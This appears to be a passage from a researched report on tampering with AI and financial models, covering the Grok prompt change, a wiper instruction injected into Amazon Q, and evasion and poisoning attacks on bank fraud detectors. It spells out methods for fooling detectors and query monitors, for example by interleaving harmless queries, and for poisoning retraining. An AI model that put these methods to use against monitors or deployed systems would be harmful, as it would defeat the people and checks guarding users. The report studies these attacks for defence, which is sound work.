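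Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. No arrest, plea or trial appears to have been reported since.

### Changes to instructions

In each of two incidents in 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of a live product built on a language model, but did not alter the model's weights.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X, often in reply to people who had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. xAI had a review process for prompt changes but acknowledged that it "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for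 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). The company reversed the change and promised more checks.

It was the second such episode in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming one person for an embarrassing answer, and no findings equivalent to the SEC's have confirmed them.

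The July 2025 incident was potentially more destructive. It involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers can add to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) relays the account of a person who claimed responsibility to the news site 404 Media. This person said they had proposed a code change to the project's public repository on July 13 and had then received administrator credentials. They added a prompt telling the assistant to wipe data, and Amazon included it in the official release of July 17. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though far fewer people would have had that version.

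Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed the main points in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). An access token in the software's build system had overly broad permissions. The intruder used it to add malicious code, which the next release picked up automatically. None of the defences that AWS describes stopped the code before release. It reached users but never ran, because it contained a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version and replaced it.

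| | Two Sigma | Grok, May 2025 | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Numbers in a parameter database | The chatbot's standing instructions | An extension's code, which carried an instruction |
| Who made the change | An employee | An employee, by xAI's account | An outsider |
| How long it was live | 21 months | Less than two days | Six days at most |
| Effect | Altered trades worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Unwanted political posts | None, because the code failed |
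| Known financial motive | Higher pay, as alleged | None | None |

Instructions are easier to change than parameters because they are written in ordinary language. The person who changed Grok's prompt didn't need to know anything about its weights. But changes to instructions are also easier to recognize, because a colleague who opens the prompt can read the new sentence and see what it is for. To recognize that a zero in a parameter database is a change, the colleague has to know what the number does and what it was before.

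The change to Grok was also easier to detect. Grok's posts were public and plainly strange, so users noticed within hours. Two Sigma's models kept producing plausible forecasts, and staff could have recognised the problem only by comparing them with the forecasts the approved models would have made. A subtler prompt change, such as an instruction to slightly favour one company's products, could last much longer than a clumsy political one, and outsiders might never learn of it.

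Instructions are also less dependable for the attacker than a changed parameter. A zeroed decorrelation parameter takes effect every time the model runs, but a language model may apply a new instruction too broadly, as Grok seems to have done, or refuse to follow it. Even without the syntax error, Amazon Q might have declined to delete a user's files.

### How often does it happen?

Two major assessments from early 2026 found little sign of tampering in practice. In their January report on IARPA's backdoor programme, Reese and colleagues wrote that they had run their detection methods on models from public repositories and had not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. They added that no one was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100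 experts, said that the feasibility of tampering in practice had not been established.

The Two Sigma case is compatible with both statements, because each is narrower than it sounds. One employee changed one firm's private models, so a scan of public repositories could not have found the changes, which also contained no hidden trigger. The safety report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, which excludes a model that forecasts share prices. Grok and Amazon Q do use general-purpose models, but the people who interfered with them changed only the instructions.

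The two assessments, though, are mainly evidence about sophisticated attacks on widely used models, so they don't show that nobody tampers with working AI systems. The evidence that these sophisticated attacks are impractical has also weakened. Later in 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues had AI agents plant working backdoors for less than $30 a run. There is now little doubt that attackers can make the edit, but it is still unproven that they can get an edited model into an important system, keep it there and profit from it.

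Reese and colleagues don't find the lack of known cases reassuring either. They point out that attackers have already uploaded model files that run malicious code on the computers of people who use them. Those files attack the computer rather than relying on a backdoor in the model's behaviour, but they show that criminals use public repositories to reach victims. Researchers at the security company Wiz also found flaws in the shared AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private models or related files. A criminal with the same access to Hugging Face could have started changing the models.

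Insiders can alter a model without such a flaw. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, rates insider threats as "moderately likely", which is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It describes the possible culprits as recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with ideological motives and people with personal grievances. Prosecutors allege that Wu wanted a bigger bonus, which fits none of these descriptions. Firms that screen employees for spies and disgruntled staff could easily overlook a researcher whose models seem to be doing well.

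Other insider cases involve theft, spying or sabotage during development. Most of Reese and colleagues' examples are alleged thefts of code or trade secrets from companies including Tesla, Google and Yahoo. They also mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code. That is closer to tampering, but the model was still in training and few details are public.

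A case that ended more recently was, according to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判* (2026), Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. In September 2024, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang logged in to a decommissioned server cluster without permission and deleted 89 terabytes of a games department's training data, and model training stopped. The appeal concluded in June 2026 with a sentence of five years and ten months. The report is an automatically generated brief, and it describes the deletion as accidental, which is hard to reconcile with sabotage. Either way, the deletion did not change how a working model behaved.

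In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, someone inside a leading AI company was willing to spy on it, but that isn't tampering with a model.

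This leaves one well-documented case of someone altering a working model's parameters, apparently for money, and no good way to estimate how many others there have been. Companies that discover such a change and quietly reverse it have little reason to publicise it. Two Sigma, however, had to explain large losses to its clients, and it answers to a regulator that can demand records. If the changes had produced only gains, investors would have had nothing to complain about. Two Sigma employs many experts in this kind of model, yet the changes went on for 21 months. A company that buys its models from a supplier and rarely checks them would probably be worse at catching them.

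## How do fraudsters get past a detection model they cannot touch?

Jian Wu could change Two Sigma's models because he worked there. A card thief or money launderer is usually outside the bank and can't change its model, so they have to find payments that it will accept. Researchers have shown that this can work against the kinds of model banks use, in some tests almost every time. But most of their experiments give the attacker things that real fraudsters would struggle to get, and the documented criminal cases involve cruder methods.

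### Why image attacks don't work on payments

A customer sends the bank a raw transaction containing an amount, a time, a recipient and a few details of the connection. The bank's software combines this data with the customer's earlier payments to compute aggregated features, such as the total sent in the past 30 days or the number of payments that day. The model scores the payment mainly on these features.

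Suppose a customer has made three payments totalling €600 in the past 30 days, and a thief wants to take €900 from the account.

| | Amount | Payments in 30 days | 30-day total | 30-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | – | 3 | €600 | €200 |
| One payment of €900 | €900 | 4 | €1,500 | €375 |
| The last of three payments of €300 | €300 | 6 | €1,500 | €250 |
| Features the thief would like | €900 | 4 | €1,000 | €250 |

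Splitting the theft makes each amount look more ordinary, but it raises the number of payments and leaves the total at €1,500. The features in the bottom row would look less suspicious, and they are consistent with one another, since €1,000 divided by four is €250. But no way of stealing €900 can produce them, because the customer has already spent €600 and the total will always be €1,500.

Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel without affecting the others. The usual methods compute the gradient, which shows how the model's output responds to a small change in each input, and then adjust the inputs in the direction that most helps the attack. Against a fraud model, the same calculation gives target values for aggregated features. The thief then has to find a real payment that produces those values, and one may not exist.

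In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested three attack methods of the kind used on images. They assumed, very generously to the attacker, that an insider could write aggregated features directly into the bank's system. The most successful method got past the attacker's own neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds also got past a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) trained on the same data.

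More recent work shows how much the impossible records matter. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on a public set of online card payments. They measured detection by PR-AUC, a score with a maximum of 1 that is higher when a model catches more fraud with fewer false alarms. An unrestricted attack cut the score from 0.43 to 0.08, but none of the altered records was valid. Such an attack can, for example, produce a record of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

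The researchers then repaired the records during the attack. On average, 93.7 valid records from a test set of about 11,800 payments changed the model's decision. When the researchers also limited the attacker to fields that a payer might control, the number fell to 4.3 and the detection score recovered to 0.41.

The same test on loan applications gave the opposite result. The unrestricted attack produced an average of only 3.7 successful records that were valid. An attack that kept the repayment arithmetic correct and changed only what a borrower controls produced an average of 2,832.3, from a test set of about 26,800. The difference probably comes from the data each model relies on. Borrowers report their own income and choose the size of the loan, but a card thief can't change the cardholder's past payments. FraudBench limits the size of each change statistically, though, so its results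 don't show how much money a successful fraud would bring in.

### Imitating the bank's detector

Carminati and colleagues avoided generating impossible payments by starting with payments that could really be made. Their attacker trains a surrogate model on other banking data, then chooses a raw payment, combines it with the victim's payment history and runs the surrogate on the result. The attacker sends the payment only if the surrogate doesn't classify it as fraud.

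The attacker needs about a month of the victim's payment history (18 transactions on average) and the ability to pay from the victim's account. The study assumes that the attacker gets both through malware on the victim's device or by phishing for the login and one-time password. Even then, the attacker fully controls only the amount and time of each payment. The money has to go to an account the criminals can use, which the victim has normally never paid before.

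An Italian-led team tested this on real customers' behaviour, using two anonymised datasets from a banking group. One held 548,833 transactions from 2012–13 and the other 470,801 from 2014–15. Neither contained known frauds, so the researchers worked with the bank's experts to add artificial ones, which made up about 1% of the data. They trained six detectors on the newer dataset and assumed the bank had enough staff to check the most suspicious 1% of payments.

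For each victim, the attacker aimed to send 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The ranges below cover these three patterns for a black-box attacker, who trains the surrogate on the older dataset.

| Detector | Ordinary artificial frauds caught | Attacker's payments accepted | Victims for whom the bank caught the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
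| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer (the bank's own system) | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, but some of their detailed results are lower, down to 45%. The attack was most impressive against the random forest, which caught 96% of ordinary artificial frauds but no more than 40% of the payments that the surrogate had screened. The near-perfect evasion of logistic regression means less, because that model missed most ordinary frauds too. BankSealer missed even more, although the researchers had to use the bank's existing settings for it, while they could tune the other models.

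A thief would care at least as much about the chance of getting caught. In the 20-payment pattern, the surrogate let through about 12 payments per victim, and the random forest accepted 63% of them. If each payment were a separate gamble, the chance of none being flagged would be:

0.63^12 = 0.004, or 0.4%

In the experiment, 7% of attacks went completely unnoticed, so the flagged payments must have been concentrated on some victims. Fewer, larger payments worked better for the thief. With five payments of €15,000, 32% of attacks went unnoticed, and the total stolen across all victims rose from €0.65 million to €8.1 million.

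### Why more knowledge barely helped

The researchers repeated the attack with better-informed attackers.

| What the attacker has | Accepted by the random forest | Accepted by the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| An older dataset from the same bank (black-box) | 60–63% | 85–89% |
| The detector's own training data, but not its features | 57–59% | 87–89% |
| The detector's features, but not its training data (grey-box) | 52–65% | 85–93% |
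| Everything (white-box) | 100% | 100% |

Having the bank's training data made the attack on the random forest slightly less successful, and knowing its features made no consistent difference. This is probably because the black-box attacker already had an older dataset from the same bank, which shows roughly what its customers' payments look like, and the victim's recent history, which adds the personal details. Since attackers can adjust little besides the amount and time, knowing exactly how the bank calculates its features may not help them choose a better payment.

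This finding might not hold for an attacker who starts with less knowledge. Both datasets came from one bank, and the study didn't test a surrogate trained on another bank's customers. Banks guard such data closely, so a real fraudster might well have to use data leaked from elsewhere.

The amount stolen is more informative than the white-box attacker's perfect record, because someone with an exact copy of the detector can discard every payment it would flag. In the five-payment pattern, the attacker stole €7.7 million with the random forest as the detector and €23.2 million with logistic regression. The random forest, the better detector, limited the loss even when the attacker knew everything about it, because fewer of the thefts the attacker wanted to make would pass.

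### Learning from refusals

Infecting a customer's device and watching their payments is much more work than stealing a card. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder possibility, in which the fraudster compromises many cards, makes test payments and notes which ones go through. The bank would block some of the cards, but a fraudster with enough of them might learn what the detector accepts.

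*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) automates this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program chooses the payment details a fraudster controls, submits the payment, and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not. It then shifts towards choices that have worked. It needs no surrogate, no sample of past transactions and no access to the cardholder's history.

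In this attack, unlike one on an image classifier, each query is itself an attempted fraud, so the program can't practice first. It has to balance looking for better patterns against repeating ones that already work. But while an altered image usually has to look normal to a person, a payment can look strange as long as the software accepts it, because bank analysts see only the few payments that the automatic checks rate most suspicious.

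The researchers compared the program with mimicry, a simpler attack that copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments. On artificial card data, the shares of successful frauds were:

| Detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Payment details only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
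| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Payment details only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The rows for payment details only are the realistic ones, because in them the attacker neither knows nor controls the histories of the card and the payment terminal. The random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%, yet one largely withstood the attacks and the other failed badly. A bank that compared the two only on past frauds would not see this difference.

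If attackers lose a card with every refusal, they would lose about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts against the neural network and 2,880 in the full 4,000 attempts against the random forest. Their success rate against the random forest would be not far above the 18% of ordinary frauds that got past it.

Decision trees can be easier to fool than neural networks. When FraudBench ran an unrestricted black-box attack on online card payments, the detection score of XGBoost, a decision-tree model, fell to 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the neural network. But many of the altered records were invalid, so this is weaker evidence about real fraud.

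FRAUD-RLA also did well on real European card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, its average success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% against a random forest and 96% against a neural network. But most features in that public dataset are disguised to protect cardholders, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the attacker controlled. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a thief could actually change.

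All the FRAUD-RLA tests used balanced data, with far more fraud than a bank would see, and a simplified detector that stayed the same throughout. The detector consisted of a learned model and a single rule that rejected extreme values. A real bank might retrain its model or add a rule during a burst of thousands of frauds, and the attacker would then have to start learning again.

### When the fraudsters control the network

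Some detectors also treat accounts as points in a network, or graph, and payments as the links between them. A graph neural network then scores each account or payment partly on what surrounds it. Members of a fraud ring often deal with one another, which produces a suspiciously dense cluster. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that they can disguise the cluster by adding camouflage links to legitimate accounts. A ring can do this because it creates many of the links that the model relies on, whereas a thief with one stolen card can't change the cardholder's history.

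Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, developed MonTi, a multi-target graph injection attack for fraud gangs. The gang adds new points to the graph, such as fake accounts or reviews, so that the detector misclassifies the gang's existing fraudulent points as harmless. MonTi chooses the features and connections of all the new points together, whereas most earlier methods added points one at a time.

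The tests covered fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance claims, but not bank payments. In the more realistic tests, the attacker designed the attack on a simple surrogate model and then used it against three specialised fraud detectors. One of them, CARE-GNN, misclassified 48% of the targeted fake news items before the attack and 88% afterwards. On insurance claims, CARE-GNN's error rate rose only from 16% to 19%. GAGA's rose the most, from 16% to 27%, or to 35% when the surrogate was also a GAGA model.

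Larger groups evaded detection more often. CARE-GNN's error rate reached 99% on fake news items in the largest groups, compared with 59% in the smallest. This may be partly because the method let larger groups add more points, up to a limit.

MonTi's attacker can see the whole original graph and some of the labels. That is plausible on a review site, where much of the activity is public. An outsider would find it much harder to see an insurer's claims records or a bank's payment network.

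Money launderers, who move criminal proceeds through accounts to hide their origin, also control part of the graph. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can reroute existing illicit transfers to other criminal accounts, but can't change their senders, amounts or times, or touch legitimate payments. On simulated bank data, rerouting up to half of the illicit transfers lowered the detector's PR-AUC by up to a fifth, while rerouting no more than one in twenty lowered it by less than 5%. Rerouting transfers at random did much less damage.

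In this white-box test, the attacker also sampled 50 versions of each attack and kept the one that hurt the detector most, which a launderer couldn't do without a copy of the model. Heijmans and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which trains the detector on examples of the attack. After that, even rerouting half of the illicit transfers lowered the detector's performance only about as much as random rerouting had lowered the original model's. Adversarial training also helped in FraudBench, where it raised the neural network's score on attacked loan applications from 0.11 to 0.32, about its normal level.

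Some evidence suggests that real fraudsters adapt to detection. *Grad* (2025) reports that fraudulent users in real-world data were 83.2% similar to honest ones, compared with 41.8% in a standard research dataset drawn from Amazon, so the older dataset may make fraud look too easy to detect. The paper describes the fraudsters' camouflage as tailored to platforms' detection methods. But the similarity doesn't prove that they had studied a model, because they could have achieved it just by imitating ordinary customers.

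### How realistic are these attacks?

All these experiments used recorded or simulated data, and none attacked a live bank. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, notes that private data and systems make such research hard to reproduce, and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers overestimate attackers, often by assuming they can send unlimited queries to an unmonitored model. They tested this on an adversarially trained image classifier. Without monitoring, a white-box attack and a black-box attack each succeeded in all 100 trials. With a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50, the white-box attack succeeded 7 times and the black-box attack 13 times before being detected.

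Attackers could do better by mixing in harmless queries. With 35 harmless rounds between probes, the two attacks succeeded 25 and 23 times, and with longer gaps they evaded the monitor almost completely. But the attacker has to guess how far back the monitor looks, and the extra queries take time and may cost money. They would cost more at a bank, because each query is a payment from somebody's account.

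Some companies hide their model's responses less well. Eykholt and colleagues recount that Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its spam model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it many emails, trained a surrogate on the scores and used it to design messages that could evade the real filter. Surrogate attacks can therefore work outside the laboratory when a service reveals enough information.

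Banks also use other checks alongside their models, including fixed rules, analysts and text messages asking customers to confirm payments. But analysts rarely review a payment that the automatic checks have passed, and a text message offers little protection if the thief has infected the victim's phone or tricked the victim into revealing the code in the message. Still, each check gives the bank another chance to stop the fraud, and a customer who reports one theft may help the bank find others.

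### What criminals actually do

Criminals defeated a learned model in one documented case. In 2018, according to Eykholt and colleagues, two fraudsters in China took high-definition photographs of other people and used a deepfake app to make them look alive. A modified phone fed these images into a face-recognition system in place of the camera's picture. The pair used the false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. This was an evasion attack, though against an identity check and not a payment model. The fraudsters seem to have succeeded just by trying repeatedly, which is no more sophisticated than the phishing pages described earlier.

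Criminals can also buy what they need to look like a legitimate customer. Genesis Market, a website that police shut down in 2023, sold stolen logins together with browser fingerprints, the device and software details that help a website recognise a returning visitor. A buyer could make a login appear to come from the victim's computer. In the toy fraud score, this would change the "new device" feature from 1 to 0 and lower the score of every payment the thief made. But the same disguise would work equally well against a bank that had no learned model, only a rule that unfamiliar devices need an extra check. The trade in fingerprints therefore shows that criminals want to defeat device recognition, but not that they have worked out how to fool a particular model.

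## Can fraudsters make a detection model learn to accept fraud?

When a disguised payment gets past a bank's detector and nobody complains, the bank records it as legitimate. The bank adds the payment to the customer's history and, when it next retrains the model, uses it as an example of a legitimate payment. Researchers in Milan have simulated thieves who exploit this by stealing a little at first and more each time. The simulated thieves did well, but it is less clear how much of their success came from corrupting the model.

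### How an accepted payment raises the limit

Suppose a bank blocks any payment larger than three times the customer's average. A customer has made ten payments averaging €100, so the limit is €300. A thief with access to the account sends €290, which the bank accepts. The new average is:

(10 × 100 + 290) / 11 = €117.27

The limit rises to about €352, so the thief sends €351:

(1,290 + 351) / 12 = €136.75

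Now the limit is about €410. The bank would have blocked the €351 payment if the thief had sent it first.

A payment exactly at the limit multiplies the limit by 1 + 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of payments already in the history. The limit rises 18% for a customer with ten past payments but only 2% for one with a hundred. Ten such payments in a row would take €6,000 from the first customer and raise the limit to €1,050. They would take about €3,270 from the second and raise the limit to about €362.

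If the customer disputes the €290 payment, the bank relabels it as fraud, the limit returns to €300, and the bank gains a real example of fraud to train on.

This toy rule has a history but no learned weights. A real detector has both, and an accepted fraud can affect each. The history changes immediately, while the weights change only when the bank retrains the model. In the first toy fraud score, a €900 payment scored 0.71, largely because the payee and the phone were new. Once the bank has accepted one payment from the thief's phone to the thief's account, neither is new, and another €900 payment would score about 0.07 with the same weights.

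### Thirty victims over two months

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested poisoning on transfers that an Italian bank recorded between 2012 and 2015. The newer of their two datasets held 475,767 payments, about 1% of them frauds. The bank's records supplied 627 real frauds, and the researchers generated the others, roughly seven in eight of the frauds, with a procedure that banking experts had validated.

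Their attacker goes through the same loop again and again:

1. Study the victim's past payments.
2. Draft payments that fit the victim's usual times and amounts, and test them on a surrogate model trained on the older dataset. If the surrogate rejects a payment, lower the amount and try again, until the payment passes or is too small to bother with.
3. Send the payments that passed, wait for the bank to retrain, and start again with larger amounts.

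If the bank flags a single payment, it freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim. The attacker's surrogate model rejected about nine in ten draft payments. The bank's detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of the payments the attacker then sent.

The bank retrained every week or every two weeks, and gave recent payments more weight:

weight = e^(−t / 4,380)

Here t is the payment's age in hours, so a payment from half a year ago counts 37% as much as a new one. This weighting helps the model keep up with customers' changing habits, but it also gives the attacker's recent payments almost full weight.

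Each simulation covered two months and thirty randomly chosen victims, and the researchers averaged three runs. A black-box attacker had only the older dataset and part of the victims' payment histories. A grey-box attacker also knew the detector's features and the retraining schedule, and a white-box attacker knew everything. The table shows the results for the greediest of three strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

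| Detector | Victims for whom the bank flagged a payment (black-box) | Stolen (black-box) | Stolen (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| Active learning | 84% | €62,549 | €279,612 |
| XGBoost | 71% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| Neural network | 60% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between the two classes) | 57% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

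The bank never caught a white-box attacker. Across all three strategies, attackers with less knowledge stole between €41,995 and €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The bank flagged a payment for 53% to 91% of their victims (the paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 55%). These rates overstate the bank's protection, because it often caught the attacker only after several successful payments. In the table's black-box attack on the random forest, the median flagged payment came ten days after the start.

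The detectors also flagged an unusually high share of legitimate payments as fraud, between 4% and 9%, because the researchers had tuned them to treat a missed fraud as much worse than a false alarm. A bank that couldn't tolerate so many false alarms would presumably lose more to fraud.

However, no customer in the simulation ever complains. Paladini and colleagues assume that thefts from a victim stop only once the detector flags something. Many real customers would notice thousands of euros missing within two months, and their complaints would stop the thefts and correct the labels.

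This assumption matters even more in Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, where the attacker could also manipulate the internet address, network, recipient account and SMS confirmation of each payment. A black-box attacker stole between €0.49 million and €1.77 million from Italian customers, depending on the detector, strategy and retraining schedule. There were 15 victims, some foreign, so the average loss per Italian victim was at least €33,000 in eight weeks. Few people would overlook a loss that large, and many don't keep that much in an account.

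### Is one gang's data enough?

Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, doubt that poisoning is practical against fraud detectors. They think payment systems process so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough to affect training. For comparison, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. In the newer Italian dataset, 1% would be about 4,800 payments.

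The attackers in the Milan simulations used far fewer. With limited knowledge, they got only about 55 to 114 payments into the bank's data, which is 0.01% to 0.02% of the total and two to four per victim. They only had to change how the detector judged their victims' payments. Many of its features describe a single customer, such as the total sent to a given recipient in the past 30 days or the time since the customer last used a given connection. Even four frauds can be a large share of one customer's payments in a month.

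I'd call this a good reply about the thefts and a weaker one about the learning.

The personal features that let a few payments have an effect can also change without retraining, as the €900 example shows. None of the study's four experiments turned retraining off while letting customers' histories grow, so the results can't separate the effect of retraining from that of the growing histories. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference overall, which suggests that changes to the model's weights contributed less than changes to the histories.

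Other results hint that frequent retraining may help attackers. White-box attackers stole nearly twice as much when the bank retrained the neural network weekly. In Ventura's white-box tests, attacks on Italian customers stole €8.7 million when the bank retrained the random forest weekly and €2.1 million when it retrained every two weeks. But Ventura's attacker starts a new round after each retraining, so a weekly schedule also allows twice as many rounds of growth. Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI lists manipulation that persists across model updates as an open problem.

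Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, read a set of labeled examples each time they make predictions, so a poisoned example takes effect as soon as it enters that set, without retraining. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on detecting network intrusions. They altered 10 of 2,000 examples by adding an artificial trigger and labeling them harmless. One model then accepted 96% of malicious traffic that carried the trigger, and the other accepted 99.7%.

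A more restricted attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labeled examples the model was given, did no systematic damage even when choosing 20% of them. A fraudster falls between these two attackers, because a fraudster can create new records but can't label them or give them impossible values. The 10-example result therefore probably overstates what a fraudster could do to a bank that used such a model.

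### Why filters miss the poison

A bank could try to remove odd-looking payments before training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) proposed such a filter in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. It uses a small set of trusted examples to define normal data, then discards training examples that lie too far from that set.

This works if the poison is extreme, but a thief who imitates the victim makes payments that are close to normal. The €290 payment is large for the toy customer, but the average transfer in the Italian data was about €1,780, so a filter that compares it with the bank's other payments would not single it out. A much stricter filter might catch it, but would also discard genuine customers' rent and holiday payments.

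Checking the labels is no easier. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, explains that poisoned examples consistent with their labels pass inspections that would immediately expose flipped labels. The bank's "legitimate" label on the €290 payment is false, but an analyst who opens the record will see an ordinary payment that seems correctly labelled.

Paladini and colleagues tested two outlier filters against attackers with limited knowledge. The filters had no consistent benefit, with changes in average losses ranging from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. The researchers attribute this variation to which victims the attacker happened to choose. If they are right, other differences of this size in the study could also be due to chance.

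Filters can even make things worse. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a quantity, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses poison to maximise:

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

The attacker cares only about damage when α is 1 and mostly about hiding when α is 0.1. TRIM, one of the filters tested, keeps the examples that best fit the model and discards the rest. Stealthy poison fits fairly well, while some genuine but unusual examples don't, so TRIM can discard those genuine examples and keep the poison. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the filters left the model less accurate than it was with no filter.

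Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built a filter, BayesClean, that accounts for the model's uncertainty. It outperformed most other filters when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. But the attacker they assume knows the training data and controls the labels, and a gang is unlikely to supply a fifth of a bank's payments. The results therefore show the risk of relying on filters more than they predict attacks on banks.

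### Training on invented frauds

Paladini and colleagues had more success with a form of adversarial training, in which the bank trains the detector on imitation fraud that it creates itself. At each retraining, the bank first trains the detector as usual. It then takes random genuine payments and changes the details that a thief would struggle to imitate, such as the recipient and the connection, but keeps the amount and time. In one example, a €3,100 transfer within Italy becomes a transfer to a Spanish account from a different network. If the detector accepts the altered payment, the bank labels it as fraud, substitutes it for the original and trains the detector again.

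The table shows how much this changed the amount stolen, averaged over the three strategies.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |

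According to the paper's introduction, the defence cut average losses by 31.89% to 95.55% where it did not completely stop a limited-knowledge attack. But in the detailed results, the 31.89% is an increase, found with the active-learning detector. Losses to a cautious black-box attacker were €61,491 with the defence and €46,622 without it. Because the results vary so much with the choice of victims, this increase may not mean that the defence did harm, but it is not evidence of a 32% benefit.

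The defence mostly works by blocking the thief's first attempt. Once a fraudulent payment had got through, later thefts sometimes grew faster than they had without the defence. In the greedy black-box attack on the support vector machine, the average weekly increase in the amount stolen rose from 105% to 204%, although the total still fell by 91% because so few victims were left. The defence therefore protects more against evasion than against the effects of poisoning, and a bank could benefit from it even if nobody tries to poison its data.

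The defence also increased false positives, by between 13.37% and 82.72% depending on the detector. If a detector wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 legitimate payments, that means about 67 to 414 more customers' payments held by mistake. Lunghi and colleagues warn that such increases may be unjustifiable when the threat is absent, and that training against one kind of attack typically doesn't protect a model from others. The Milan results support the second warning. A version of adversarial training designed for image attacks gave the neural network no consistent protection, and black-box attackers stole 13% more from the network trained this way than from the ordinary one.

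### Have criminals tried it?

Spammers have tried to make Gmail's filter accept spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report that any of them damaged the filter, so they are good evidence that spammers want to corrupt it but only weak evidence that they can.

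Gmail users can label messages themselves, which makes poisoning much easier to try. The nearest equivalent at a bank is probably the text message that asks a customer to confirm a suspicious payment. A thief who controls the customer's phone could answer yes, and the bank might then train its model on that answer.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, comparing each new model with the old one, and testing it on a fixed set of known cases before release. These precautions suit a mass campaign like the one against Gmail. They would be less likely to reveal an attack that uses two to four payments from each of thirty accounts, because a change confined to thirty customers barely affects the bank's overall totals.

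There seems to be no similar public account of a campaign to poison a bank's fraud model. A bank might not recognise one, because payments of €290, then €351, then €410 would look the same whether the thief was trying to retrain the detector or just testing how much could be taken from the account.

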